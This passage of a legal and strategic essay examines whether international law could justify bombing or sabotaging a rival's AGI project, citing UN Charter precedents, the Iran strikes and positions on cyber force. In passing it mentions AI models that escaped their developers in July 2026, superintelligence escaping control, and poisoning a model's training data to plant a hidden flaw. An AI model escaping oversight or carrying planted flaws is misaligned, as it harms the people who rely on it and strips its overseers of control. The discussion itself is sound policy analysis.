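Waiting also carries a risk of war, because a rival with AGI might attack later, so r is only the risk that a strike adds. If the chance of war is 4 per cent without a strike and 6 per cent with one, r is 2 per cent. If a strike made war less likely overall, r would be negative, which would count in favour of striking. But for that to happen, the strike would have to cause a lasting delay or make the rival less hostile.

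The calculation is kinder to sabotage than to bombing. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the victim discovers the sabotage, a 10 per cent chance that discovery leads to bombing, and a 20 per cent chance that bombing leads to a major war. The risk from one act of sabotage is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01,

or 1 per cent. This is below the limit if the war would be five times as bad as defeat and the warning is certainly correct. An attacker that started by bombing would face the full 20 per cent risk, which is above every limit in the table.

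Sabotage passes only narrowly, however. If the chances of bombing and of major war were both twice as high, the risk would rise from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. Repeating the original sabotage five times, with the same risk each time, would bring the total to about 4.9 per cent. No government could estimate these probabilities accurately enough to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 4 per cent one. Past cyberattacks are a rough guide to the first steps, but no country has bombed a nuclear power's data centres in peacetime to stop an AI project.

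## What international law says about striking first

The UN Charter binds both the United States and China. Article 2(4) forbids them to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The two exceptions are self-defence and force authorised by the Security Council.

Under Article 42 of the UN Charter, the Security Council may authorise force to maintain or restore peace. A threat to the peace is enough, so the Council could lawfully approve a preventive attack. But approval needs votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent members, which include the United States and China. Each would veto an attack on itself, so a state that attacked either of them would have to claim self-defence.

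Article 51 of the UN Charter says that nothing in the Charter shall impair the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a member. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace, and a state using it must report to the Council immediately. Other states may help a victim that asks for help (collective self-defence).

An armed attack is graver than an ordinary use of force. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in 1986 that a minor border incident may break Article 2(4) without giving the victim a right to fight back. The United States has long disagreed, claiming that the right of self-defence may apply against any illegal use of force.

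A state that uses force unlawfully has to stop, promise not to repeat it and compensate the victim, as D’Alessandra explains in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026). Other states must not help it. In 2026 Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States over Iran to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal, according to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026).

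Courts could do little about an American or Chinese attack, because neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court or accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Other governments would therefore be the main judges of whether the attack was legal. Their reactions would also shape the law, since customary law develops from what states do and what they say they have a right to do.

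### The Caroline and Webster's test

The best-known test for striking first predates the Charter and arose from an incident in 1837. That December, rebels against British rule in Upper Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and American sympathisers used a steamboat, the Caroline, to supply them. On the night of 29 December a British force crossed to the New York shore, seized the boat, set it on fire and sent it drifting towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died in the raid.

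Britain called the raid self-defence. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its force had done nothing unreasonable or excessive after crossing the border. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the test in 1842 but insisted that the raid had met it. He regretted that Britain had not apologised at the time, and Webster let the matter drop.

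Webster's two demands are now the conditions of necessity and proportionality, which apply to all self-defence, including the response to an attack that has already happened. Necessity means that the state has no peaceful way to deal with the attack. Proportionality limits the state to the force it needs to deal with the attack, though it may use different weapons from the enemy's.

Read literally, Webster's words would rule out almost any planned operation, since a government with no moment for deliberation could not prepare an air raid. They have been more useful as a demand for strong proof. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal used them against German defendants who said that Germany had invaded Norway in 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. The tribunal rejected this defence because it found that Germany had acted at most to prevent an Allied occupation at some later date, not to stop an imminent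 landing.

### Three readings of Article 51

On the strictest reading, a state may use force in self-defence only after an armed attack has occurred. Iran's Mission to the United Nations takes this view in its *Letter dated 30 June 2025* (2025), as does Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025).

The wording of Article 51 supports them. Outsiders can also usually confirm that an attack has happened, whereas a prediction of one often rests on secret intelligence. If each side in a crisis could lawfully strike first out of fear of the other, the law would encourage the race to shoot first that Schelling described.

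One objection to a strict reading of Article 51 is that a state might have to absorb a first strike that destroyed it. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who otherwise read the article strictly, partly answered this objection by arguing that an attack begins when the enemy irrevocably sets it in motion. On his view, the United States could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor. This argument helps only if the defender can detect the approaching force and knows that it intends to attack.

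Others accept force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun. The American and British governments have long held this view. Article 51 says that the Charter does not impair the "inherent" right of self-defence. Both governments argue that "inherent" means the right existed before 1945, and that it covered imminent attacks when Webster and Ashburton discussed it.

Defenders of the strict reading reply that the 1837 precedent is a poor guide, because states could then lawfully go to war for many reasons, and the Charter was written to end that freedom. That is a serious historical point, but it would be strange for the law to forbid a state from stopping a missile attack minutes before launch, and few governments would obey such a rule. The Stanley Center, an American foundation, accepted preemption provided that the attacker must prove the threat was real and imminent.

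The most permissive reading would also allow force against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. The White House's 2002 national security strategy came close to this reading. An essay from the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, argued that a threat's gravity and probability matter more than its timing. It said no responsible policymaker who knew a rogue state was planning a nuclear strike would wait until it was imminent.

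The American lawyer John Yoo made a similar argument in terms of expected harm, meaning the damage an attack would do multiplied by its probability. A 1 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people and a 50 per cent chance of one that would kill 200,000 both have an expected harm of 100,000 deaths. If only expected harm counted, a government would have as much right to strike in the first case as in the second, even though the first attack will almost certainly never come.

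This reading is therefore very hard to limit. The United States and China can each kill many millions of the other's people, so each would always have an excuse to attack and would know that the other had one too. The Hoover essay's example is more persuasive because it assumes that the enemy is already planning a strike, whereas a state that only fears what a rival might do with a new weapon knows much less.

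### The line that the UN panel drew in 2004

In September 2003, six months after the invasion of Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned that the American doctrine could set a precedent for the lawless use of force. He then appointed a panel of 16 former officials and diplomats, including Brent Scowcroft, a former American national security adviser, and Qian Qichen, a former Chinese foreign minister. The United Nations published the panel's report, *A more secure world*, in 2004.

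The panel accepted that a threatened state may use force on its own authority if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it and the force is proportionate. Its example of a threat that is not imminent was a state acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. The panel said that a government fearing such a threat should take its evidence to the Security Council. It reasoned that if the Council refused to authorise force, there would by definition still be time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and the government could propose military action again later.

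The panel drew this line mainly because it thought other states would claim the same right. It wrote that "allowing one to so act is to allow all."

Neither side in the argument over Article 51 got everything it wanted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, Washington had hoped for explicit approval of preemptive action and had feared a rule that allowed force only after an actual attack. The panel did not propose rewriting the article, but it urged the Security Council to consider early action against threats that were urgent though not imminent, such as terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. At a 2005 summit, UN members declared that the Charter was sufficient to address the full range of threats, which gave the Bush administration's doctrine no support.

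The panel's reasoning has two problems, however. The last chance to prevent an attack may come long before the attack is imminent, and the Council may fail to act because a permanent member is protecting a friend or itself. Governments that want a looser definition of imminence base their argument on these problems.

### What the International Court of Justice left open

The ICJ has never ruled on whether a state may use force against an imminent attack. In the Nicaragua case, decided in 1986, Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and supporting the Contra rebels. The United States said it was defending El Salvador, which it claimed Nicaragua had attacked by arming guerrillas there. Because this argument concerned alleged past attacks, the Court expressly gave no view on imminent ones.

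The court rejected the American defence for other reasons. It held that sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if they do enough damage, but supplying weapons to rebels is not. The American action also failed the test of necessity, because it began months after El Salvador's government had beaten back the guerrillas' main offensive.

In Armed Activities (2005), the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda for sending troops deep into its territory. Uganda also denied that it was acting against an anticipated attack, so the Court again left the question open. But the Court described the security needs listed in a Ugandan military document as essentially preventive. It added that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" outside the article's limits, and that a concerned state can go to the Security Council.

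The second judgment does not settle the argument over imminent attacks, but it weakens the legal case for attacking a threat that is still distant. In its letter of June 2025, Iran claims that the ICJ has consistently ruled out force against potential future threats. This overstates the remarks about Uganda by presenting them as a long line of decisions.

In a third case, Oil Platforms (2003), the Court closely examined the United States' claim that it had acted in self-defence when it attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States said the second attack was a response to a mine that had badly damaged one of its warships. The Court found no conclusive proof that Iran had laid the mine. It also found that, even if Iran had, the response would have been disproportionate, because the ship had not sunk and none of the crew had died.

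### From an imminent attack to a closing window

After 2001, several governments loosened their definition of an imminent threat because officials who found a terrorist plotter might not find him again before he struck. In 2012, US Attorney General Eric Holder said that judging whether a terrorist posed an imminent threat included considering the "window of opportunity to act".

Daniel Bethlehem, the chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office until 2011, published principles on self-defense in 2012. He wrote that officials deciding whether an attack is imminent should consider how soon and how likely it is, whether it belongs to a continuing series, how much harm it would do, and whether they will have another chance to stop it with less harm to bystanders. Under his principles, they may call an attack imminent without knowing where it will happen or exactly what form it will take,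 but only if they have a reasonable and objective basis.

The State Department's legal adviser endorsed these factors in 2016, and Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general, adopted them in a speech in January 2017. Wright presented them as a way to apply the old rule to terrorists. He still denied that a state could use force against a more remote threat, the same British position that one of his predecessors had explained to Parliament in 2004.

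Lawyers who study cyberattacks reached a similar view. The 2017 edition of the Tallinn Manual, which a group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre, discusses a "last feasible window of opportunity" to act in self-defence. Most of the group would let a state act before it is attacked if the enemy was clearly committed to an armed attack and the state would otherwise lose its chance to defend itself effectively.

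D'Alessandra calls this "contextual" imminence, as opposed to "temporal" imminence, in which the attack is about to arrive. Suppose an enemy has decided to attack in ten days and will hide its missiles tomorrow. An attack ten days away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, but a strike today would be defensible on the contextual view because the enemy has decided to attack and the chance to stop it is about to disappear.

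This version of self-defence differs from prevention because it requires the enemy to have committed to an attack. If the enemy is about to acquire the missiles but has not decided to use them, a state that waits loses only the chance to keep the enemy weak, which is the usual motive for a preventive attack. The argument for loosening the imminence requirement is reasonable when there is good evidence of a planned attack, but it does not remove the need for that evidence.

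### How states judged Osirak and the doctrine of 2002

The June 1967 war is the usual example of states tolerating a preemptive attack. Neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly adopted Soviet proposals to condemn Israel. But Israel initially told the Council that Egyptian forces had moved against it, so governments could accept its case without deciding whether striking first was lawful.

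The UN Security Council had to judge a first strike in 1981, after Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel told the Council that it had used its "inherent and natural right of self-defense" under Article 51. According to the United Nations record, another speaker objected that Israel had cited no law, only quotations from a few commentators whose views were long outdated. Britain's representative said there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity, which echoed Webster's wording.

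UN Security Council *Resolution 487 (1981)* strongly condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It passed 15 to 0, with the United States and China both in favour, and is still the clearest collective judgement on a preventive attack in peacetime.

American officials gave different reasons for their vote. According to one statement quoted by Just Security, there was no evidence that Iraq was planning an attack, and the mere capacity to destroy another state does not justify force against it. But Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the Council that her government's judgement rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. The difference matters because the first explanation makes a preventive attack unlawful even after negotiations fail, while Kirkpatrick's suggests it might then be lawful.

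When it invaded Iraq, the Bush administration's main legal argument was that Iraq had broken the ceasefire terms the Council set after the 1991 war, and that this revived the Council's earlier authorisation of force. It did not test its 2002 doctrine in court or in the Council. Many governments rejected the ceasefire argument too, but the decision to rely on it suggests that American lawyers did not expect other states to accept a right of preventive self-defence, even though the president had just announced a strategy that seemed to depend on one.

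Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007 and drew almost no protest. That lack of protest is weak evidence that the law has changed, because Israel said nothing in public and so claimed no right that others could accept or reject.

### The legal arguments over Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel gave the Council several justifications for attacking Iran in June 2025. *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025* (Danon and Sa’ar, 2025) described the threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes as "existential and imminent". The letter said Iran had secretly accelerated its work on a bomb, planned to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years, and had already fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024. It also called the operation part of an ongoing armed conflict and the "last window of opportunity" to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons.

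That last phrase defines the window as the time left to stop Iran from getting the weapon, rather than the time left to stop an attack. Israel had a better argument than it did in 1981, because Iran had attacked it directly and openly called for its destruction. But the letter does not identify a decision by Iran to launch a nuclear attack, and Iran had no nuclear weapon to launch one with.

Ten days later, the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) relied on the collective self-defence of Israel and never used the word "imminent". It argued that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith, and that its record since 1979 made it too dangerous to assume it would not use a nuclear device.

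Iran answered that neither country had suffered an armed attack by Iran, that slogans and historical grievances were irrelevant, and that American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet on 15 June, two days after Israel struck. It did not mention the two missile barrages it had fired at Israel in 2024. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) points out that both followed Israeli attacks on Iranian or allied officials. Even if the barrages were unlawful, Israel would have to explain why they made it necessary to bomb enrichment plants eight months later.

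The American justification for the second war was broader. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) called the new attack the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". It said that any analysis of whether the threat was imminent had to consider decades of Iranian conduct, including the seizure of the American embassy in 1979.

In April the US State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, set out the full argument in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). Rubinstein says that the conflict had continued since at least June 2025, because the ceasefire after the first war was only a pause. He argues that a state in an ongoing conflict does not have to show again that an attack is imminent or that force is necessary and proportionate, and he does not rely on imminence to justify the war.

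If this were right, a state could fight once, agree to a ceasefire and attack again months later without any new reason. Just Security objects that Rubinstein confuses two bodies of law. One sets the rules soldiers must follow once an armed conflict exists, and capturing a single soldier can be enough to start one. The other governs whether a state has the right to use force, which does not depend on whether a conflict already exists. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict before February 2022, but that did not make Russia's full-scale invasion lawful.

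There were problems with the facts too. President Trump had announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025. The earlier legal adviser whom Rubinstein cites had said only that a state that lawfully began using force against an armed group need not reassess imminence before each further action. He did not say that the state could ignore necessity and proportionality.

A footnote in Rubinstein's statement may matter more for the future. In it, he argues that nobody should have to wait until a hostile state has a nuclear missile ready to launch, and that the "last effective opportunity" to defend a population from a rogue regime would come before the regime had a nuclear weapon and the means to deliver it. Elsewhere, citing Bethlehem, he says that a judgement about imminence should consider how destructive the weapon is, how secretly states develop it and whether there will be later chances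 to reduce the threat.

But Bethlehem was writing about armed groups that already meant to attack. Rubinstein applies the idea to a government that might or might not use a weapon, and treats its repeated threats as evidence that it would. Threats are some evidence, but they are poor proof that a government will launch a nuclear attack. Mao's China was also loudly hostile to the United States and never used its bomb.

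Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave another reason on 2 March. He said the United States struck first because Israel was going to attack Iran anyway, and Iran would then retaliate against American forces. D'Alessandra quotes the legal scholar Eliav Lieblich's reply that a state cannot preempt the response to an attack it is helping to make, and would first have to withdraw its help and use its influence to stop its ally. Rubio later retracted the claim.

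Lawyers were divided about the 2025 attack on Iran and mostly critical of the 2026 attack. In 2025, the Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen thought the imminence of the nuclear threat was an important point in Israel's favour. They found the second attack harder to justify, because the first had set Iran's programme back. CISAC's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to the two scholars, called the 2026 attack a war of aggression and claimed a consensus of experts. According to another article in Just Security, the critics were too certain, given the long history of violence between Iran and the United States.

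Governments were much more cautious than the lawyers. PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that when the Security Council met on 28 February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the American and Israeli strikes, citing Article 2 of the Charter. He also condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours. Russia and Pakistan condemned the strikes on Iran, and Colombia warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defence.

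Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part, but avoided calling the strikes unlawful. Canada and Australia supported American action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026).

This was far from the unanimous vote of 1981, and it could be the start of a change in the law. But a new rule would need states to claim or accept a legal right to such an attack. Canada and Australia endorsed the aim of the attack without saying that international law allowed it, and both had reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington. Even Rubinstein preferred to argue that the war was already under way rather than claim such a right.

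### The American and Chinese positions

The United States officially accepts self-defence against an imminent attack, a position set out in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. The government's 2016 statement of its legal policy used Bethlehem's factors to decide whether an attack is imminent. According to Just Security, the United States has never adopted preventive self-defence as a legal theory. That accurately describes its formal claims, though the 2002 National Security Strategy and Rubinstein's footnote both come close to adopting it.

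American lawyers have sometimes worried about what other countries would do with a looser rule on self-defense. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, they relied on a vote of the Organization of American States to justify stopping Soviet ships. They decided not to use Article 51, partly because the Soviet Union could have made the same argument about American missiles near its borders.

China's stated position is much narrower. In a June 2005 paper on UN reform, the Chinese government said that states should neither amend nor reinterpret Article 51. It said states could use force without the Security Council's authorisation only in self-defence when under armed attack, and it left the Council to judge whether an urgent threat existed. This was stricter than the panel report that Qian Qichen had helped write six months earlier, which let a threatened state decide for itself whether an attack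 was imminent.

China has taken the same position on Iran. At the Council meeting in February 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American and Israeli strikes "brazen", according to VOV World (2026). The United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* reports that he also condemned the use or threat of force in international relations and found it shocking that the attack came during negotiations.

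China has been less strict in practice than in its statements. It called its 1979 invasion of Vietnam a "self-defensive counterattack", citing Vietnamese raids across the border, although it also wanted to punish Vietnam for invading Cambodia. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, says that China strikes only after the enemy has struck. But it distinguishes a political "first shot" from a tactical one, and says that if another country violates China's sovereignty or territorial integrity, China may fire first on the battlefield.

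The textbook is not a legal opinion, but it shows how a government can keep a strict rule against attacking first and still do so, by deciding that the enemy has already attacked in some other way. The United States interprets "imminent" broadly, while China has more room to interpret "armed attack" broadly.

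## Whether building AGI could justify self-defence

Whether a state may lawfully attack a rival over AGI depends on what the rival is doing and on how one reads Article 51 of the UN Charter. The table shows whether an attack would be lawful in each of the five cases under each of the three readings.

| What the rival is doing | Strict reading | Imminent attacks included | Distant threats included |
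|---|---|---|---|
| A. Planning a very large data centre | Unlawful | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| B. Running training that should yield AGI | Unlawful | Unlawful, unless the rival has committed itself to an attack | Arguable |
| C. Holding AGI that it has not used militarily | Unlawful | Unlawful, unless the rival has committed itself to an attack | Arguable |
| D. Preparing an attack with AGI | Unlawful until the attack begins | Lawful if the attack is imminent or this is the last chance to stop it | Lawful |
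| E. Carrying out an AI-run cyberattack | Lawful if the cyberattack amounts to an armed attack | Lawful on the same condition | Lawful on the same condition |

Bombing the site of a planned data centre (case A) is unlawful on the strict reading, and would be even if the law allowed self-defence against imminent attacks, because nobody has attacked and no attack is imminent. Even someone who accepted force against distant threats would struggle to call the bombing necessary, since the attacking state still has time to try export controls and negotiation.

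The victim of an AI-run cyberattack (case E) may defend itself under any reading of the law if the damage is grave enough, but it must identify the attacker. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self-defence*, part of an online collection of governments' legal positions, quotes the Dutch government's view that a state needs convincing proof of who is responsible. The United States sets a lower standard in its statement in Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of the United States of America (2021)*, under which a state judges the facts for itself and must act reasonably but need not be certain.

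The attacker might also be a company's model that no government controls. A state is responsible for a company's actions if it directs or controls them, or later adopts them as its own. If the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 had wrecked a Chinese power station, the United States would probably not have committed an armed attack. Brazil and France generally deny a right of self-defence against private attackers, while Germany and the United States accept it.

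The real dispute is about cases B, C and D. In case D the rival is preparing an attack. George Brandis, then Australia's attorney-general, pointed out in 2017 that a cyberattack could kill large numbers of people in a split second, and asked whether a state had no right to act before it happened. Like most of the Tallinn Manual's experts, he would let a state strike an enemy clearly committed to attacking if it would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. France accepts force before a cyberattack only if the attack is about to happen "in an imminent and certain manner". Germany accepts self-defence against an imminent attack, but not strikes on an attacker who has not yet initiated the attack.

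Brandis has the better argument, because a state that had to wait for an AI-run attack to start might have no time to respond. But his test requires evidence that the enemy has decided to attack, and such evidence is usually missing in cases B and C.

### The last-window argument for an early strike

The best legal argument for attacking during training extends Brandis's reasoning. Suppose again that a rival will finish training on 1 March and copy the weights to secret sites the next day. If AGI would soon let the rival disarm its enemies without warning, February is their last chance to defend themselves.

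Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make a similar argument in defence of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect powerful states to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an "imminent threat to their continued existence". They write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that critics mistake self-defence for aggression when they call threats of sabotage coercive.

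The UN Charter's test for self-defence is an armed attack, and building a powerful technology is not one. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one, and neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on AI. The Charter's drafters also rejected a proposal to extend the ban on force beyond armed force, according to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force*. If severe economic pressure on another country is not force, research that might one day enable it can hardly be an armed attack.

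The early date does not by itself make a strike unlawful. Suppose American intelligence intercepted an order from China's leaders to disable American nuclear forces as soon as the model was ready. The training run would then be part of a planned attack, and bombing it in February would be defensible on Brandis's test. Without such an order, the United States would be attacking a capability based on a guess about China's intent.

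The same distinction applies once the rival has AGI. If it sent its neighbours an ultimatum, it would break Article 2(4), which also forbids threats of force. An illegal threat is still not an armed attack, but it would be much better evidence of a decision to attack than the model's existence.

Because AGI also has civilian uses, training a model is weak evidence that a government plans a war. Many warnings that a rival was close to AGI would be false, and even a correct one would not reveal the rival's intentions.

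An attacker would also have to show that nothing short of force would work. The United States says that before using force in response to a cyberattack, states should consider whether defensive measures short of force would be enough. Against a rival close to AGI, Washington could tighten chip controls, isolate its nuclear command systems and offer mutual inspections. Bombing a nuclear power would also be hard to reconcile with the Dutch government's position that a state acting in self-defence must avoid measures that risk escalation and are not strictly necessary.

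These alternatives would come too late only if AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage almost at once. If the owner needs years to turn a model into weapons, as Karl Mueller expects, the victim could still defend itself after training ends. The last-window argument for an early strike therefore depends on a forecast that is probably wrong and on an intention to attack that nobody has shown.

### When sabotage counts as force

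Sabotage is easier to defend legally than bombing because some cyber operations do not amount to a use of force. Rule 69 of the 2017 Tallinn Manual says that a cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that qualifies as one. The type of weapon does not matter, so code that opens a dam above a town is a use of force, just as bombing the dam would be.

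Where the comparison is unclear, the Tallinn experts suggested looking at how severe, immediate and direct the harm is, how deeply the hackers intruded, and whether the operation was military. They offered these as factors governments would probably consider, not as binding criteria.

Governments broadly agree that an operation likely to kill or injure people or physically damage property can be a use of force, but they disagree about operations that only stop computers from working. France, the Netherlands and Norway accept that some of these could be uses of force, and the Dutch government does not rule out treating an operation with very serious financial effects as one. American military lawyers ask whether the operation causes physical damage or injury that would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it. The Pentagon warned in 2020 that the target might judge the operation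 differently.

Most governments think an armed attack must be graver than other uses of force, causing death, serious injury or significant destruction. Singapore would also include a long outage of critical infrastructure, even without physical damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) notes that economic hardship does not qualify, so China could not claim an armed attack merely because sabotage cost a company money.

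The United States claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force, so the threshold that matters for Washington is the lower one, between force and lesser interference. Up to 2022, no victim state had called a non-destructive cyber operation against its critical infrastructure a use of force, so state practice offers little guidance on where that threshold lies.

### What the law forbids below the level of force

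A cyber operation that is not a use of force can still be illegal. States may not use coercion to intervene in one another's affairs, meaning they may not take away another state's control over matters it has a right to decide for itself, such as its political and economic system. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Prohibition of intervention* includes a Canadian example in which hackers disrupt a gas pipeline to make a government change its position in energy negotiations.

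Secret sabotage of an AI project is harder to classify, because a government that does not know about the sabotage cannot be giving in to it. But the United States has said that coercive interference with a country's ability to protect public health, including through vaccine research, could be an illegal intervention. By analogy, sabotaging a Chinese government laboratory to take away China's choice to develop AGI could also be illegal intervention. The argument would be weaker if the target were a private company working on a commercial product.

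Sovereignty may add a wider prohibition. Lahmann (2021) describes a continuing dispute over whether sovereignty in cyberspace is a rule that a state can break or only a principle behind other rules. If it is only a principle, hacking a foreign laboratory is illegal only when it breaks a more specific rule, such as the ban on intervention.

Visek (2024), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, traces the American position to a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser. Egan said that remote operations on computers in another country are not automatically illegal, particularly if they have little or no effect there. The United States repeated this position in 2021. It accepts that some operations short of a use of force break international law, but it has not said exactly which.

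China takes a much stricter position on hacking. According to Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, China considers sovereignty legally binding and lists penetrating another state's networks without authorisation, or disrupting or damaging its infrastructure, as possible violations. On that view, American hackers could break international law by entering a Chinese laboratory's network, even before altering any files. The same would apply to Chinese hackers entering American networks.

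Beijing is vaguer about the use of force. It urges states to be prudent in applying the law of self-defence to cyberspace, and EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, says China generally avoids specifying how existing law applies. The Chinese state magazine Beijing Review (2025) has been more willing to discuss the threshold. In an article accusing American intelligence agencies of repeated sabotage, it cited the Tallinn Manuals on when a cyber operation becomes a use of force.

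### Corrupted data and burned servers

Suppose American hackers secretly alter the data on which a Chinese company is training a model, and the company loses six weeks. Nobody is hurt and no machine breaks. Under the American test, this is very unlikely to be a use of force. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 03*, an analysis of a hacked power grid, finds that a lack of destructive effects weighs strongly against calling an operation an armed attack. France also considers whether the effects are limited or reversible, and a developer with good checkpoints could reverse most of the effects here. China could call the operation a violation of its sovereignty, but it would have no right to respond with a missile strike.

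That could change if the altered data left a hidden flaw in the finished model and people died because a hospital relied on it. Several governments count the consequences that an attacker could reasonably expect, so the operation would probably be a use of force if the hackers could have foreseen those deaths. It could also change if the hackers repeated the sabotage. France and Singapore would combine the effects of connected attacks, so a long campaign could become an armed attack even if no single operation was grave enough.

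Suppose the hackers instead disable the cooling and safety systems, and 50,000 chips burn. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips are worth $1.5 billion. A bomb that did this would be a use of force, so the code would be too. It would probably also be an armed attack, although governments have set no figure for how much destruction is enough. Some of the Tallinn experts thought Stuxnet was an armed attack.

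China could then claim a right to defend itself, and not only by hacking, since the United States itself says that a state may sometimes answer a cyber armed attack with physical weapons. The United States also holds that any illegal use of force triggers the right of self-defence, so China could claim that right even if the hackers had burned far fewer servers. American lawyers could not reject that claim without abandoning their own government's position.

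### Countermeasures, necessity and the Security Council

A state that could not claim self-defence might call its sabotage a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise illegal act that is lawful because it responds to another state's illegal act. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must aim to make the wrongdoer obey the law again, and may not involve force. Before acting, the injured state normally has to demand that the wrongdoer stop.

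Building AGI breaks no rule of international law, so the first state to sabotage a rival's project could not justify doing so as a countermeasure, which must respond to an illegal act. If the sabotage was illegal, the victim could take countermeasures in response. If the United States and China signed a treaty limiting AI training and China broke it, the United States could respond with countermeasures such as disrupting the forbidden training run, but not by bombing the data centre. Even without a treaty, the United States can take unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as expelling diplomats.

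Another possible defence is necessity. Under Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state may plead necessity only if breaking an international obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes that obligation, or of the international community. A state that helped create the danger cannot plead necessity.

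In one way, necessity suits AI better than self-defence. If the danger is that a superintelligence might escape its makers' control and kill everyone, that would be an accident, so there is no armed attack to prevent. *Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity* argues that some uses of force that governments describe as self-defence belong under necessity instead. It calls necessity an excuse, not a justification, because the act still breaches international law, although the danger reduces the state's responsibility for it.

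The International Court of Justice has also been somewhat flexible about when a peril is imminent. Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube because it feared environmental damage, and pleaded necessity. In 1997 the Court said that even a distant peril could be imminent if it was already certain and inevitable, but it rejected Hungary's plea, partly because the dangers were uncertain. An attacker would also struggle to show that the peril from superintelligence was certain, because experts disagree about whether it would escape human control.

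The other conditions would be hard to meet too. If the United States were racing to build superintelligence, it would have contributed to the danger, and it could begin by stopping its own companies from building it. Bombing Chinese data centres could also start a nuclear war, which would damage everyone's essential interests.

Even if an attacker met all these conditions, necessity might not excuse force. It cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not set it aside, and lawyers often describe the ban on force as one. Some scholars argue that only the ban on aggression is peremptory, which would leave room to excuse smaller uses of force. But the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted Article 25, thought that any exceptions should come from the rules on force themselves. This makes necessity a weak defence for an airstrike, though a better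 one for sabotage that destroys nothing.

*Article XII*, a draft treaty provision on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tries to solve the problem by agreement. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and lets a party take measures ranging from cyber sabotage to military attack if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or "imminently intends" to. Except in emergencies, the party must first try other approaches, such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that airstrikes under such a provision should come only after all other diplomacy has failed.

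The draft replaces the requirement that an attack be imminent with a requirement that the development of a technology be imminent. States that joined might be able to consent in advance to the use of force on their territory, because force used with a state's consent is lawful. But the draft also covers states that have not joined, and a treaty cannot take away their rights under the Charter. If China stayed out, an American strike on a Chinese laboratory would be no more lawful than it would be without the treaty.

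States have less drastic legal options than force when a danger is uncertain. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle already obliges states to act against severe risks from AI without waiting for conclusive evidence, and to cooperate with one another. It uses this duty to support restrictions on AI development. The principle would give the United States a reason to regulate its own laboratories and negotiate with China, but it would not create a right to bomb Chinese laboratories.

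The Security Council could not authorise an attack by either country on the other, because the target would veto it. The attacker could also veto any resolution condemning its strike. The Council would be more useful if both countries feared a project in a third country that had no veto.

### What would happen if both countries had the right

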